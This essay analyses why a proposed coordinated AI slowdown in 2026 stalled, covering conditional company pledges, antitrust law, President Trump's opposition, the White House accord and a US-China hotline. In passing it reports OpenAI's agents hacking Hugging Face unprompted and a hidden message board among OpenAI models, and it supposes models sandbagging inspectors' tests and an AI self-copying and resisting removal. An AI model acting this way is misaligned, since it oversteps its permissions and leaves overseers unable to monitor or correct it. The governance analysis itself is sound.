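2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

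Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever other companies did. Puel calls this the first time a laboratory had promised to act alone, but also describes the measures as modest. Outside evaluators can publicly report how fast a company is moving without slowing it down.

Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory and xAI had agreed that AI should slow down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft to the list and notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against the idea two days earlier. Nvidia would probably lose chip sales in a slowdown.

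### What each party's restraint depended on

Almost everyone attached a condition to slowing down, and the condition was usually that someone else act too.

| Who | What they proposed | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | An option to pause frontier development | A way to verify that others had paused |
| AI workers, July | Preparations for a possible slowdown | Companies and governments, which would have to act on the petition |
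| Anthropic, September | Outside evaluators inside the company | Nobody else |
| Amodei, September | Limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries | Other companies and government support |
| Amodei, September | Coordination with authoritarian governments | Those governments' willingness, and verification |
| OpenAI, Google and xAI, September | A general slowdown | Assurance that competitors would not exploit it |

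The last condition is Martin's reading of the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. A chief executive who sincerely wanted to slow down would therefore have had to explain the cost to investors, and neither that pressure nor the dilemma between the companies involves China.

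If four companies each promise to slow down only once the other three have done so, none of them will slow down. The usual solution is a contract that takes effect for all of them at once, but US antitrust law makes this risky.

### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay a model for six months on its own, but if four companies agree not to release a better model for that long, their customers lose the benefit of competition, much as drivers do when oil producers agree to pump less.

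Such an agreement can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions.

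Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued those four companies, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement.

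The subscribers' lawsuit looks weak because American courts generally want evidence that competitors committed to a common plan, and publicly agreeing with an essay falls well short of that. But even a weak lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against the next meeting.

Critics suspect the companies have exaggerated the problem. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable because an exemption written for safety could also help four powerful companies keep prices up or newcomers out. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce survey in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

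Congress has allowed a compromise before, in the Defense Production Act. In 2020 the government used the act to sponsor an agreement that let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the pandemic and gave them a defense against antitrust claims. Officials supervised the cooperation, which reduced the risk of a hidden cartel. A similar arrangement for AI would need an administration that wanted companies to slow down.

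Even without such an arrangement, a company could legally slow down by itself.

### Trump's response

President Trump did not want a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. It also reports that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. His stated argument was therefore mostly about the benefits of AI, though rivalry was part of the policy behind it.

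He also argued against close supervision. Duball quotes him as saying that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them. Complexity is a poor reason to leave supervision to the companies. Aircraft are complex too, which is partly why governments employ specialists to inspect them. The agencies Trump named pursue criminals, but OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

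*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month, cited in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The published figures do not show how many would still want a slowdown if China did not slow down too.

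### The White House accord

Instead of agreeing to a slowdown, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page agreement at the White House on 29 September. Trump announced it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's new term for AI in general. The text they signed is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

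Each company promised four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
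4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first layer is clearly a response to the Hugging Face incident. The third resembles Amodei's first step, but an auditor who visits occasionally sees much less than an evaluator with an employee's daily access. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Huang had opposed a slowdown less than three weeks earlier but helped gather support for the accord, which suggests that he did not see it as a slowdown.

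The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to reports in Semafor and Politico cited in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). He discussed it with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, when they sat together at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, and later circulated a draft. As far as anyone has reported, the setting was a coincidence, and neither report attributes any role in the accord to Xi. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

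The accord set no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei and Zuckerberg described it as a start, and Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves some questions open.

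In December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, such as hiring an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards are settled, and companies that miss a deadline still face no announced penalty.

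The accord is more like the Seoul commitments of 2024 than a treaty. It is more specific than those commitments about who should check companies' work, but it does not require companies to define a level of risk at which they would stop.

### The hotline with China

Xi's state visit in September also produced steps by the White House to establish an AI incident-reporting hotline with China and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomes these steps in a footnote to his November essay.

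A hotline could help in the kind of crisis that RAND rehearsed in its exercises, where American officials had to work out whether China or an uncontrolled AI was behind a cyberattack. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from a laboratory in California and attacked a power company in Shanghai, an American official could warn Beijing within minutes, before anyone there mistook the attack for an act of war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, even though they didn't trust each other much.

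But governments choose what to say over a hotline. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat for more than a decade, and they could have given the same false explanation over a hotline. A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. OpenAI did not notice its models' message board for months, so the White House could not have warned anyone about it during that time.

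The two governments soon had another opportunity to go further, when Trump travelled to China on 18 November (McFaul 2026, *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*). Two visits in two months show that the rivalry did not prevent talks, but talking is much easier than agreeing to limit AI. A hotline reduces the danger of misunderstanding but leaves each country free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

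### Who would stay ahead

Amodei says the United States would keep its lead in AI under a coordinated slowdown. That makes the idea more acceptable to the US government but less so to China's. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

Whether a deal would do so depends on what it limits. Suppose that American models are eight months ahead and that both countries are improving at the same speed. If both agree to halve their speed, the gap never closes, and China needs 16 months to reach today's American level. If they instead agree to a ceiling on capability that starts at today's American level and rises at half the present speed, China can continue at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, so it catches up with the United States in 16 months.

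China has reason to prefer the ceiling, while the United States has reason to prefer equal speeds. The ceiling is arguably better for safety, since it slows only the most capable models, which are probably the most dangerous. But an American president who accepted it would have to tell voters that he had agreed to give up the country's lead.

Salib proposes changing what China can expect if it refuses a deal. He wants the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal, and export controls on chips are the most obvious way to throttle. If China expected tighter controls to put it 20 months behind, a deal that kept it eight months behind would look better than it does now.

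Such a threat has to be credible and reversible. The United States has changed its chip policy several times since 2022, so Chinese officials may doubt that it would keep up the pressure, or that it would relax the controls after a deal. China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Threats may also increase enmity. If the negotiations then fail, greater enmity makes a race more dangerous in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues.

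Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The government would therefore need to offer something other than looser controls in return for restraint, such as access to models, safety research or a lower risk of catastrophe. The lower risk might be enough if Chinese leaders shared Amodei's view of the danger, since they would then want a slowdown for their own sake.

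### How each side could check

A pause is easier to verify than pacing. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, so inspectors could find the largest data centres and check them for prohibited training runs. Under a pacing agreement, training continues, and inspectors have to judge whether models are improving too quickly. They would need to test unreleased models, and a company that wanted to cheat could train its model to do badly on the tests or give inspectors an older one.

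AI that does AI research makes the problem worse. A thousand copies of a model looking for better training methods use the same chips in much the same way as a thousand copies answering customers' questions, so an inspector could not tell the two apart by counting chips.

Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pacing, because someone who works inside a company every day can see what its researchers and models are doing. He cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

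Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks the comparison with bank supervisors fails. In Karpf (2026), *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he writes that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can't fine it, and the company could presumably withdraw the invitation. This is a good objection to relying on evaluators to discipline a company, but a weaker one to using them to verify that it has kept an agreement. If OpenAI promised to slow down on condition that Anthropic did, OpenAI would mainly need to know whether Anthropic had kept its side, because it could penalize a breach itself by speeding up again.

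It is less clear whether evaluators could work across borders. The United States and China would each have to open their most advanced laboratories to evaluators the other trusted, and both governments would expect some of these visitors to be spies. Using evaluators from a neutral country might help, as might letting evaluators report only whether a company had complied. Limiting reports in this way would protect secrets but make it harder for anyone to check the evaluators' judgement.

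An agreement on warning signs would demand less of the governments. They could decide in advance which events would trigger a joint slowdown, such as an AI copying itself to outside computers and resisting removal. Each could continue at full speed until such an event occurred, so neither would have to give up anything based on a forecast. The first report could go over the hotline. But the government whose company had caused the incident would have a strong motive to conceal it, and the agreement would help only if a warning sign appeared before the catastrophe.

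### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf argues that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself when its interests conflict with its moral concerns, and he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. This argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere.

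Altman delayed OpenAI's public share sale, saying that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that OpenAI was nevertheless seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Postponing the share sale relieves some pressure from the stock market but does not slow model training.

The form of a slowdown determines how much it would protect incumbents. A rule with a fixed cost favours them. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on outside evaluators, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a start-up with $50 million might give up. A limit that applies only to the most capable models has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while others catch up. The fall in AI stocks after Amodei's essay suggests that investors did not expect a slowdown to benefit the industry.

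The motives of the people giving a warning also don't determine whether it is correct. OpenAI's agents did hack Hugging Face, and METR, which does not sell AI models, investigated the incident. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes the dangers worse, but they disagree about who should have the power to stop it.

### What prevented a slowdown

Only the measures that did not depend on rivals went ahead. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and later delayed a model by six weeks. The six signatories of the accord promised controls that each could set up alone. No company joined a shared limit on the rate of progress, although the heads of four leading companies had said they wanted AI to slow down.

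Rivalry with China was only part of what stood in the way of a slowdown. The proposal for a shared limit among American companies faced their distrust of one another, the demands of investors, antitrust law and opposition from President Trump. The first three would exist even if China had no AI industry. The role of rivalry in Trump's opposition is harder to judge, because he wants American dominance but also dislikes regulation in general. Coordination with China was supposed to supplement a slowdown among democracies, and there was never such a slowdown for China to undercut.

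China had more influence on what people were willing to propose. Besides rejecting a full pause, Amodei insists on keeping the chip controls that China most wants lifted. Even the industry's keenest advocate of slowing down told reporters after the White House lunch that the United States had to "win safely". People may therefore have ruled out some options before anyone negotiated over them, and that kind of influence leaves little record.

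A law that removed the domestic obstacles would be a clearer test. In November Amodei outlined five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, and that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Trump could still veto a bill. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) also warns that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with the pace of AI.

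If such a law passed, American companies would no longer need to wait for one another or fear an antitrust suit for obeying it. Opponents seeking to repeal it would have to rely much more on the argument about China, which would make it easier to see how much of the earlier resistance had been about China.
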